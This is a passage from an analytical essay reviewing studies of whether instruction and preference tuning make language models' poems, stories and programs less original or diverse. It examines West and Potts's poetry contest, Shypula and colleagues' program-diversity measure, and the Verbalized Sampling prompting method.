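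Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that tuning a model can make people's work more alike, because the same people wrote alone, with a base model, and with InstructGPT. But InstructGPT was trained both to follow instructions and to please raters, so either kind of training could be responsible. Padmakumar and He didn't ask anyone to rate the essays. Readers may have liked the ones written with InstructGPT best, just as Doshi and Hauser's raters preferred the stories written with help from GPT-4.

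## Four-line poems: originality against preference

Unlike Padmakumar and He, West and Potts asked people to judge the texts they studied. The base model won every comparison for originality but none for pleasantness.

### The contest

West and Potts had GPT-4 list everyday topics, then asked each model for four-line poems about them. They compared three models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network): the Llama 3.1 base model; Llama-Instruct, Meta's assistant version of it; and Tulu-Full, the Allen Institute's version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They left out smaller models because those were noticeably worse at the task.

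For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they picked five poems at random from each model, for a total of 15 poems per topic. Participants from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, saw two poems at a time and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. Each question was a separate task, so that one wouldn't influence the answers to another. Each of the 12 combinations of topic and question had 60 comparisons, for a total of 720.

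To turn the comparisons into a ranking, West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each poem a strength $s$ and assumes that poem $i$ beats poem $j$ with probability

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A poem with a strength of 3 would therefore beat a poem with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Software finds the strengths that best fit the judges' choices, and the strongest poem wins the contest. These are the numbers of contests each model won:

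| | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The most original coffee poem was about adenosine, the molecule whose receptors caffeine blocks, and ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" The most pleasant one called coffee "a soothing friend". West and Potts attribute this second poem to Tulu-Full in one part of the paper and to Llama-Instruct in another, so the results comparing these two aligned models may contain a mistake. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the base model's results.

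### How much four wins can show

If all 15 poems had been equally likely to win, the base model would have had a one-in-three chance of winning each originality contest and a $(1/3)^4$, or one-in-81, chance of winning all four. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the chance that some model would win all four would be one in 27.

The other two rows of the table are much closer to chance. A model with a one-in-three chance of winning each contest would lose all four pleasantness contests about 20% of the time, and one preference win out of four is about what you'd expect from chance. The base model's median preference rank was 10.5 out of 15, where 8 would be average, which is better evidence that people liked its poems less.

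Four wins also don't show that the base model's poems were usually more original. A model whose poems varied a lot could take both first and last place in every contest, and West and Potts report the originality winners but not the average ranks. They defend this choice by pointing out that people tend to judge art by its best examples, as poetry contests do. That makes sense for someone who can choose from five poems, but less so for someone who reads only the first.

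The winners are somewhat uncertain because each poem took part in only eight comparisons per contest on average, so a few odd choices could have changed the result. The experiment also covered only four-line poems on four everyday topics, written by three models that came from one base model. I don't expect the result to reverse for sonnets about grief, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

Similarities between the poems may also have affected the judging. All five of Llama-Instruct's sleep poems begin with "Softly". According to the paper's appendix, three of its five coffee poems begin "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two begin "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". A judge who saw several pairs might have found these openings unoriginal partly because they had just read the same ones in other poems. If so, the contest measured some of the aligned models' lack of diversity as well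 as each poem's originality.

The base model's winning poem about sleep addresses sleep using "thy" and could pass for minor nineteenth-century verse. It stood out among these 15 poems, but it might not stand out in an anthology of Romantic poetry.

### Whether people disliked originality

West and Potts also compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the four topics, the correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality.

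West and Potts describe originality as slightly negatively correlated with preference, but a correlation of −0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero. With four contests of 15 poems each, the average correlation between unrelated rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.13. The judges seem to have ignored originality rather than disliked it, while pleasantness made some difference to their preferences.

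If raters ignore originality, a reward based on their choices neither encourages nor discourages it. But preference tuning will still make pleasant poems more likely, and if the easiest way to write one is to say that a rich aroma fills the air, the model will do so repeatedly. Originality would then be lost as a side effect, and developers could probably recover some of it by rewarding it directly. Other researchers think raters actively favour familiar text, a "typicality bias", which would make the loss harder to avoid.

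### Random numbers and games

West and Potts see the poems as one example of a broader loss of unpredictability. Another is that the aligned models favour 7 when asked for a random number from 0 to 10. Raising the temperature didn't solve this. When the smaller aligned models' next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, they still chose numbers less evenly, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

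When the models had to give ten numbers in a row, three of the four large aligned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. A random list of ten such numbers usually contains about three repeats, as did the base model's lists, while the aligned models' lists most often contained none.

In rock-paper-scissors, the models played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see their probabilities and played whatever would beat their likeliest move. They also played a version of hide-and-seek against a similar program. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the large models:

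| | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71 |
| Base | −15 | +51 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | −21 | +6 |
| Tulu after DPO as well | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu-Full | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The Tulu rows help separate the effects of the post-training stages. Supervised fine-tuning hurt performance mainly in hide-and-seek, DPO made the model more predictable in both games, and the final reinforcement learning changed little. The poetry contest included only Tulu-Full, so it can't show whether the stages affected poems in the same way.

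I don't think unpredictability in these games is creativity. Rolling a die is perfectly unpredictable but involves no ideas. "Rock" is never an original move, and its value depends entirely on the other player not expecting it. In a poem, an unexpected word also has to be worth reading, so choosing rhymes at random would rarely improve the poem.

People are also bad at being random. They favour 7 and avoid repeats, much as the aligned models do, but they can still write poetry. A random number generator would let Llama-Instruct play rock-paper-scissors perfectly without changing its poems about coffee.

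Training that teaches a model to put most of its probability on one answer could still produce both the 7s and the rich aromas. The games are therefore some evidence that post-training narrows a model's behaviour in general, but they don't show that its best poem has become less original.

### Originality without human judges

On originality alone, the contest favours the base model, at least if originality is what strikes a reader as original. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured it differently and got the opposite result. They asked models for single lines of poetry and calculated what share of each line's short word sequences had never appeared in the model's training data. GPT-4o also scored the lines for quality, with all the doubts that automatic judges raise. The final score was the harmonic mean of originality $o$ and quality $q$,

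$$\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

which is low if either part is low. This is close to the standard definition. The results below use five-word sequences:

| | Originality | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, a base model | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, its post-trained version | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Lines by people | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Post-training improved both parts of the standard definition, so by that definition it made this model's lines of poetry more creative. However, Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one such pair of models. They also note that an earlier study by Ximing Lu and colleagues found that RLHF made text less original, measured against a large collection of web pages.

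The low originality score for people is suspicious because their lines were probably already on the web, in which case being published lowered the score. A new sequence of words can also express an old idea. The line "Lifting fog from morning's earliest light" may never have appeared before, but readers could still find it stale.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers closely read passages of fiction to test how well new word sequences predict creativity. Half of the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker* and half from models. The writers rated whether short expressions made sense alone, made sense in context and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

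Expressions with rarer word sequences were more likely to be creative, but even the rarest quarter didn't qualify as creative in about 91% of ratings. In a small follow-up with newer models, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but it didn't make sense to a judge in context. A measure that only counts new sequences would reward it, along with what Kant called original nonsense. Saakyan and colleagues compared models with people, not base models with aligned ones, so their study helps evaluate the measure but not the effect of alignment.

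### Whose judgment of value

The standard definition also requires the poems to be good, which could mean that West and Potts's judges found them pleasant or that they preferred them. The aligned models' poems were more pleasant and, on average, preferred, but the base model won one preference contest. West and Potts print all the competing poems only for coffee and sleep, and the base model won neither of those preference contests, so its win must have been for weather or smartphones. If the same poem was also the most original, it has a good claim to be creative under the standard definition.

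Experts might disagree with the crowd. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or former students on American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 samples of an author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material.

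The same 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Another 131 people from Prolific also judged the pairs. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair, and the majority decided.

The experts preferred the human excerpt for its writing quality in 82.7% of pairs, while the lay judges did so in 44%. Lay judges often praised writing for flowing well or being easy to follow. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, the imagery and whether the emotion seemed justified. One lay judge complained that an excerpt's sentences were unbearably long, although the excerpt was imitating David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences.

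The experts also agreed with each other far more than the lay judges did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 to 0.67 and the lay judges 0.07 to 0.22. West and Potts also recruited judges through Prolific, though four-line poems may be easier to compare than prose. If their judges agreed as little as these lay judges did, the rankings would be noisy, which is another reason not to rely too much on any one contest.

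Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, the experts preferred the model's excerpt in 62% of pairs and the lay judges in 69%. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a version of this experiment with 516 lay readers. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that were only prompted, but 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning seems to have removed many of the clichés and other habits that the experts disliked.

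The two experiments show that an aligned model can write prose that experts like if it gets more training, though here that meant training on the work of an author's whole career. They don't show how experts would have judged a base model, because neither experiment included one. The task was also imitation. An excellent imitation of Marilynne Robinson may be valuable, but its style can't make it original. Experts' approval is therefore better evidence of value than of originality, the two parts of the standard definition.

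Lasting influence is a third standard, and West and Potts appeal to it when they suggest that aligned poetry may be enjoyable but less impactful. This standard can conflict with the judgment of experts as well as crowds. When Emily Dickinson's first editors published her poems in 1890, they smoothed out some of the rhymes and punctuation that later readers came to value. But most strange poems are forgotten, so people not much liking the adenosine poem doesn't suggest it will last. No experiment can measure lasting influence in a few weeks, so West and Potts's suggestion is only a prediction for now.

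### Newer studies of poems and stories

More recent studies use far more text. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in over 40% of its poems. For a haiku about incarceration, an OLMo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

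Depending on the model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31–50% of its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because each model wrote around 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rhymes that occur only once, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover more of the total.

The models also used thousands of rarer rhymes, and even the one with the smallest range rhymed almost 3,800 different words. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they can produce varied language but seldom do. That fairly describes their vocabulary, but a rare word doesn't make a poem original, and some of the rare words were mistakes, such as "dimened" for "dimmed". Matthews and Hamilton make no claim about the poems' quality. They also tested only models that had already learned to follow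 instructions. Without base models for comparison, the study can't show whether post-training caused the repetition.

The same problem affects a study of names in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Many characters were called Elara or Elias. To measure repetition, they calculated the probability that two named characters picked at random would have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

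$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For instance, ten characters, four named Elara and six with unique names, would give $12/90$, or 13%. The models averaged 7.3%.

Forbidding each model's 20 most common names had limited success because other names became common in their place. Gemma, for example, started calling characters Hemlock. Mozo Quesada and colleagues reduced the probability to 0.4% by having models write stories with blanks for the names, suggest several sets of names, and use a set that contained no names that had become too common.

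They then had three readers, one of them the paper's first author, compare some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. A majority of readers found one story more creative in ten comparisons, choosing the ordinary version in seven and the version with more varied names in three. The sample is far too small to show that varied names make stories worse, but there was no sign that the stories with much more diverse names were more creative.

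This study doesn't compare base and aligned models either. It compares some "base" models with "thinking" ones, but "base" here only means that the model isn't using its reasoning mode.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, provide more evidence of a link to post-training. They had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts like "Write a story" and found a lighthouse in about half. They could search for the source in the training data of one model, OLMo 3, because its developers had published it. Eleven typical words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", were rare in the base model's training text. At least one of them appeared in 3% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8% of those used for DPO and 11% of those used for reinforcement learning.

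This suggests that preference tuning helped make lighthouses common, but they appeared far less often in the training data's stories than in the model's. Hamilton and Mimno don't know why the model picked up this pattern so strongly. They also didn't have the base model write stories, which would have shown whether lighthouses were already common in its writing.

Such a test may have to leave out the base model. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but excluded the base model because its stories weren't coherent and kept breaking the word limit. West and Potts had less trouble with this because they asked for only four lines and kept generating until they had 20 poems of the right length. Their contest therefore compares only usable poems from the base and aligned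 models, and doesn't count how many attempts the base model needed.

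## Programs and stories counted only when they work

Shypula and colleagues had models write short programs, ran them, and counted how many different working programs each model produced, so failed attempts lowered a model's score. By this measure, post-training made models more diverse, even though the working programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive.

### How to count different programs

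Shypula and colleagues made the 108 tasks by taking problems from programming competitions and removing the question, so each task describes an input without saying what to do with it. One task supplies lists of four decimal numbers and asks for a function that processes them. The example numbers look like latitudes and longitudes, so a model might calculate the distance between two cities, but a function that finds the largest number would be equally acceptable.

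A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and produces some output. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they give the same results on all the test inputs, of which each task has at least ten. If a model writes $K$ programs $g_1, \dots, g_K$ for one task, its effective semantic diversity is

$$\frac{\left|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k)=1\}\right|}{K}$$

Here $V(g_k)$ is 1 if program $k$ is valid and 0 if it isn't, $S(g_k)$ is the list of results it gives, and the vertical bars count the different lists. The score is the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of all outputs, including invalid ones. The main reason for using programs is that no person or language model has to judge the outputs.

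The 19 models in the experiment were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, in two sizes each, and versions of them from different stages of post-training by Meta or the Allen Institute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task with each of three prompts, for a total of 3,456 programs per prompt. One prompt gave only the task, another added two example programs, and the third also asked for a description of the program before the code.

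Shypula and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Each score here belongs to one model with one prompt, so $d$ measures how clearly the scores separate two kinds of model, not how different their programs would look to a reader.

| Comparison | Effective semantic diversity | Diversity of structure | Diversity of embeddings |
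|---|---|---|---|
| From base to post-trained | +1.34 | −1.10 | −1.53 |
| From supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning | +0.77 | −1.30 | −1.86 |
| The same, among valid programs only | −1.31 | −0.32 | −1.39 |

The first row shows how earlier researchers could find that post-training reduces diversity. Shypula and colleagues found that an embedding-based measure gives base models the best scores even when very few of the models' programs run, since broken programs can also differ from one another in many ways.

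Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a large gain over base models ($d$ = 1.36). Some of that gain may come from learning to present an answer properly. Models often surround a program with other text, so Shypula and colleagues wrote software to extract the code, which they found especially hard with base models. A base model could lose credit for a good program because the software failed to find where the program ended.

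Reinforcement learning produced the sharpest contrast. Three pairs of Tulu 3 models, each tested on three prompts, give nine comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The reported significance levels imply that in all nine, the model with reinforcement learning had higher effective diversity but also repeated itself more among its valid programs. This result is very consistent, but it comes from one family of models.

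Shypula and colleagues also conclude that preference tuning makes programs more alike in form while preserving their variety in content. To measure form, they converted each program to a syntax tree, standardized the variable names, and checked how many small subtrees two programs shared. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because among valid programs, preference tuning clearly reduced variety in content, while its effect on variety in form was too small to distinguish from zero.

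### An example with 32 outputs

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and all different. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 are valid, but only 14 of those are different. It scores 14/32, or 0.44, although half of its valid programs are repeats.

Comparing 8 out of 8 directly with 14 out of 28 would be unfair, because a larger sample is more likely to contain repeats. For valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues therefore use the share of pairs that differ, which is one minus the measure that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used for characters' names. The base model scores 1. If each of the tuned model's 14 distinct programs appears twice, 364 of its 378 pairs differ, and it scores 0.96. If one program appears 15 times and the other 13 appear once each, only 273 pairs differ, and it scores 0.72.

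Here, alignment both reduces diversity among working programs and raises useful diversity. Two working programs from the tuned model are more likely to be the same than two from the base model, but 32 attempts produce 14 different working programs from the tuned model and 8 from the base model. The larger count matters to someone who wants many usable ideas. The higher chance of repeats suggests that the tuned model may be running out of new working programs.

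The tuned model's advantage depends on the number of attempts. If it can produce only those 14 working programs, its score falls to 0.22 at 64 attempts. A base model that kept producing one new working program every four attempts would stay at 0.25 and overtake the tuned model after 56 attempts. Shypula and colleagues prove that the score must approach zero for any model that can produce only a limited number of distinct meanings, so they can compare models only at a fixed number of attempts. They used 32 throughout.

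Shypula and colleagues found that the smallest models, with as few as 500 million parameters, produced the most distinct working programs relative to their size. They suggest that someone who needs a huge number of varied programs might save computing power by generating many outputs from a small model. This may not work if small models run out of new programs sooner than large ones, which they leave for others to test.

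Preference tuning also doesn't have to cause so much repetition. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that standard methods raised reward but often reduced diversity, and introduced a training method that raised both on several creative tasks. Developers can choose what kind of diversity the method promotes and how much weight diversity gets. With this method, the tuned model in the example might produce 28 valid programs, 20 or more of them distinct.

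### Moving the quality threshold

The tuned model wins in the example because a program counts only if it runs on every test input. The table below changes that rule and assumes that all the failed programs differ from each other. The numbers are invented in every row except the first and third.

| What a program must do to count | Base: distinct programs | Tuned: distinct programs | Higher score |
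|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 (1.00) | 18 (0.56) | Base |
| Run on at least half of the test inputs | 17 (0.53) | 16 (0.50) | Base |
| Run on every test input | 8 (0.25) | 14 (0.44) | Tuned |
| Also do something useful | 4 (0.13) | 9 (0.28) | Tuned |
| Also be something few programmers would think of | 2 (0.06) | 1 (0.03) | Base |

The ranking reverses between the second and third rows. It has to reverse somewhere, because the base model has more distinct outputs when everything counts and fewer when only valid programs do. The second reversal, in the last row, is possible but depends on which model has more of the rare, very good ideas, which counting valid programs doesn't measure. West and Potts's originality contests, which the base model won, applied nearly the strictest possible standard, because only the best poem counted.

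A better prompt could also reverse the result under the same rule. If 15 of the base model's programs ran, and all 15 were different, the base model would score 0.47, higher than the tuned model's 0.44.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) measured how much a Llama 3.1 model's summaries of news articles varied in meaning, without applying a quality threshold. When the model had trained only on summaries of online posts, it scored 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.35 with GRPO, 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO. But when supervised fine-tuning used the news articles, every version scored 0.30 or 0.31, so preference tuning made almost no difference. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always reduce variety, even when summaries count regardless of quality. It's also debatable whether less variety is a loss in this task, since several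 summaries of one article ought to say much the same thing.

A study can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the whole trade-off between diversity and quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) does this for a method that combines a base model with an aligned one. It plots each of 11 measures of diversity against each of 2 measures of quality, and checks how often each method reaches a point that no other method beats on both. Readers can then compare the methods at whichever balance of quality and diversity they prefer.

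### Stories, with a model as the judge

Nobody can run a story to see whether it works. For creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark the outputs. The set of creative-writing prompts in their appendix has ten. The judge gave each story up to 10 points on each of six criteria, including readability, relevance to the prompt, plot and originality, and the total became a quality score with a maximum of 1. It also marked how similar two stories were in their ideas and themes. A pair of stories then scored

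$$(1 - \text{similarity}) \times \text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2$$

and a model's score was the average over a sample of pairs. Instead of excluding bad stories, this formula counts them for less. How far such a judge can be trusted is a separate problem, though Shypula and colleagues themselves warn that models may learn to exploit its tastes.

In creative writing, post-trained models again did better than base models ($d$ = 0.80), although their stories were far less diverse before the weighting ($d$ = −3.21). Preference-tuned models also did better than supervised fine-tuned models, but by a smaller margin ($d$ = 0.62).

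The weighting strongly affects these results, because the difference between each pair is multiplied by both quality scores. Suppose a base model's stories all have a quality of 0.6 and differ from each other by 0.5, while a tuned model's have a quality of 0.9 and differ by 0.3. The base model scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the tuned model scores 0.24. If the formula counted quality only once, the base model would score higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.27. Neither formula is obviously right.

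Shypula and colleagues also tried a cut-off, where a pair scored 1 if its diversity and quality were both above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. (As printed, the rule checks the quality of only one of the two stories.) In creative writing, this doubled the gap between base and post-trained models to 1.67, but the gap between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning shrank slightly, to 0.58. In brainstorming, the cut-off reduced that second gap from 0.15 to −0.02. The likely reason is that many of the base models' outputs fell below the cut-off, while outputs from models with supervised fine-tuning had often cleared it already, and improving them further didn't raise the score.

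In brainstorming, the task where people most obviously want a range of ideas, preference tuning had no clear advantage over supervised fine-tuning under either rule.

The averages also don't show a large difference between Meta's post-training and the Allen Institute's. The scores below, multiplied by 100, are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on the natural-language tasks. The quality and diversity columns are for the prompt without examples.

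| | Quality | Diversity before weighting | Score, no examples | Score, two examples | Score, examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56 | 60 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | 68 | 57 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Tulu-Full | 92 | 21 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 69 | 29 | 11.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

When the prompt has no examples, both aligned models in the poetry contests score below their base model. Tulu-Full scores higher than the base model when examples are included, but Llama-Instruct never does, and the same is true of its 8-billion-parameter version. Its stories are somewhat better than the base model's but much more alike, so it scores lower even on a measure in which quality counts twice.

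Small differences in this table may not mean much. Across the Tulu 3 models, those with reinforcement learning beat those with supervised fine-tuning in only four of nine comparisons. This doesn't fit well with the advantage Shypula and colleagues report for reinforcement learning in creative writing. Llama-Instruct's deficit is much larger and appears with every prompt.

### Whether running is enough

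Counting only valid outputs comes closer to the standard definition of creativity than Mohammadi's measures did, because random characters almost never form a program that runs. But running without an error is a very low standard of value. A model that wrote 32 programs, each of which ignored its input and returned a different number, would get a perfect score of 1, because all of them are valid and no two have the same meaning.

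Shypula and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required every program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. The main results barely changed, with a $d$ of 1.27 between base and post-trained models. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on odd kinds of output, but 32 useless programs could pass this test too if each returned a list with one number.

The test for sameness has a similar problem. It compares the type of a result as well as its value, so a program that returns the whole number 5 counts as different from one that returns the decimal 5.0. But two programs that sort a list by different methods count as the same, because the sorted lists are identical. A new and much faster sorting method would get no credit. Brainard, who thinks a product's creativity comes from the process behind it, would object to measuring creativity by a program's output.

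Hills and Bird would object to the threshold itself. A program may contain a brilliant idea but crash because of a missing bracket, which a programmer could fix in seconds. By their account, it could still be creative, as the torturer's failed rack was. But someone who wants to add thousands of programs directly to another model's training data can't use the ones that crash, and may need only that the rest run.

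The program scores don't measure originality, so 14 different textbook exercises count as much as 14 inventions. The story scores include originality as one of six criteria. Raising a story's originality from 2 points to 8 adds 0.1 to its quality score, as much as the same improvement in its spelling, grammar and layout.

### Why the two 2025 studies disagree

West and Potts's human judges saw only usable poems, so a base model's failures didn't count against it, and one outstanding poem was enough to win. Shypula and colleagues asked mostly for programs, where one mistake can ruin an output. They counted every failure against the model and gave every distinct success equal credit, however ordinary it was. They judged programs by running them and stories by using another language model. In the example with 32 outputs, West and Potts's method would amount to drawing five of the base model's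 eight working programs and asking people whether any was more original than the tuned model's. The base model's 24 failures and the tuned model's lead of 14 to 8 wouldn't matter. Any of these differences could produce opposite conclusions, and because the studies differ in task, measure and judge, comparing them can't show which one did. The measure probably matters most, since within Shypula and colleagues' own experiments the direction of the result depends on whether failures count. The choice of models matters as well. On stories and other writing, without examples in the prompt, Shypula and colleagues' scores put the base model ahead of both aligned models from the poetry contests, so the two studies may not disagree at all about those models.

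## Asking for several answers at once: lost ability or changed default

If you ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee in five separate conversations, you may get the same joke each time, but if you ask once for five jokes, you will probably get five different ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned this difference into a method in *Verbalized Sampling* and concluded from its success that aligned models keep much of the variety they seem to have lost. If they are right, a good part of the narrowing measured by Mohammadi and by West and Potts is a changed default rather than a lost ability.

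### How the method works

With this prompt, the model writes five possible answers and gives each a probability. For example, it might offer five coffee jokes marked 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Software can then draw one at random using those probabilities, or keep all five. Zhang and colleagues drew one answer in simulated conversations, where each turn needs a single reply. In their creative-writing tests, they kept every answer and repeated the request until they had 30 texts for each prompt. The prompt can also limit the model to answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. Lowering the threshold made the answers more varied.

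The model generates these numbers as text, just as it generates the jokes, so they aren't the probabilities with which it would actually produce each joke. Zhang and colleagues think the method works because a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives a very typical one, but the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes with their probabilities resembles the range the base model learned.

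They tested this idea by asking models to name US states. When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming states like California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities instead, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The explanation predicts this match, although a model could also produce it if it had learned which states people talk about most.

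### What the method gained

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The models continued poems, wrote stories from opening lines and told jokes, with 100 prompts for each task. Measured by the distance between their embeddings, the texts were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when the models wrote one text at a time.

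For the opening "Without a goodbye", one model kept writing about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about the last star in the universe going out, a DJ who collapses behind his turntables, and a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia.

People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

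| | One text at a time | A list of texts | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The paper's headline gain of 25.7% in "human evaluation scores" comes from the row for poems, where the raters judged diversity, not quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the models in the experiment, judged quality. By its scores, the standard version of the method lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first, or produce its answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger ones.

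A test with mathematics problems doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition problems with each prompt, then trained smaller models on the problems and solutions. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three sets of test problems. Training on problems written one at a time reduced the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from the standard version of the method raised it to 36.1%, evidently because those problems were more varied.

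For jokes, though, simply asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in the table. A model that writes a list can avoid repeating earlier jokes because they are in its context. West and Potts's aligned models did this when they gave ten random numbers in a row, repeating numbers less often than chance would produce. So a varied list doesn't prove that a model has recovered the base model's range of answers.

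*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question, and found that the method did about as well or worse. When the models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, also asking for probabilities raised coverage from 92% to 94% for a small Llama model but lowered it from 93% to 87% for GPT-4o. The probabilities may matter more for poems and stories, where they account for most of the gain in the human ratings. Whichever part of the prompt produces the gain, the prompt does not change the model's weights (its parameters).

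### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues also propose a reason why preference tuning narrows a model. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters have this tendency, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias.

To put this into the mathematics of preference tuning, they take the log of an answer's probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is. The reward is then

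$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also allow for noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, which makes no difference to the result.) Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for drifting, gives

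$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power $\gamma$ matters. Any bias towards the familiar makes $\gamma$ greater than 1.

Suppose the base model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\gamma = 3$, the new probabilities are in the ratio $0.6^3$ to $0.4^3$, or 0.216 to 0.064, which rescales to 77% and 23%. Tuning has strengthened the base model's tendency to produce the first joke because raters found that joke a little more familiar, though no funnier.

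To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model, and the estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

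This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of that preference may be reasonable. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear text may also be more probable. West and Potts's judges showed at most a slight dislike of originality, so this preference may be weaker for poems than for the answers in HelpSteer.

The estimate of $\alpha$ also has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For a joke of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. If the rewards are on the same scale and $\beta$ is 0.01, as it was for the small Llama 2 chat model, $\gamma$ is 1.57, and the favourite joke goes from 60% to only 65%. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, it would go to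 94%. The bias could therefore explain a little of the narrowing or nearly all of it, depending on how weak the penalty is.

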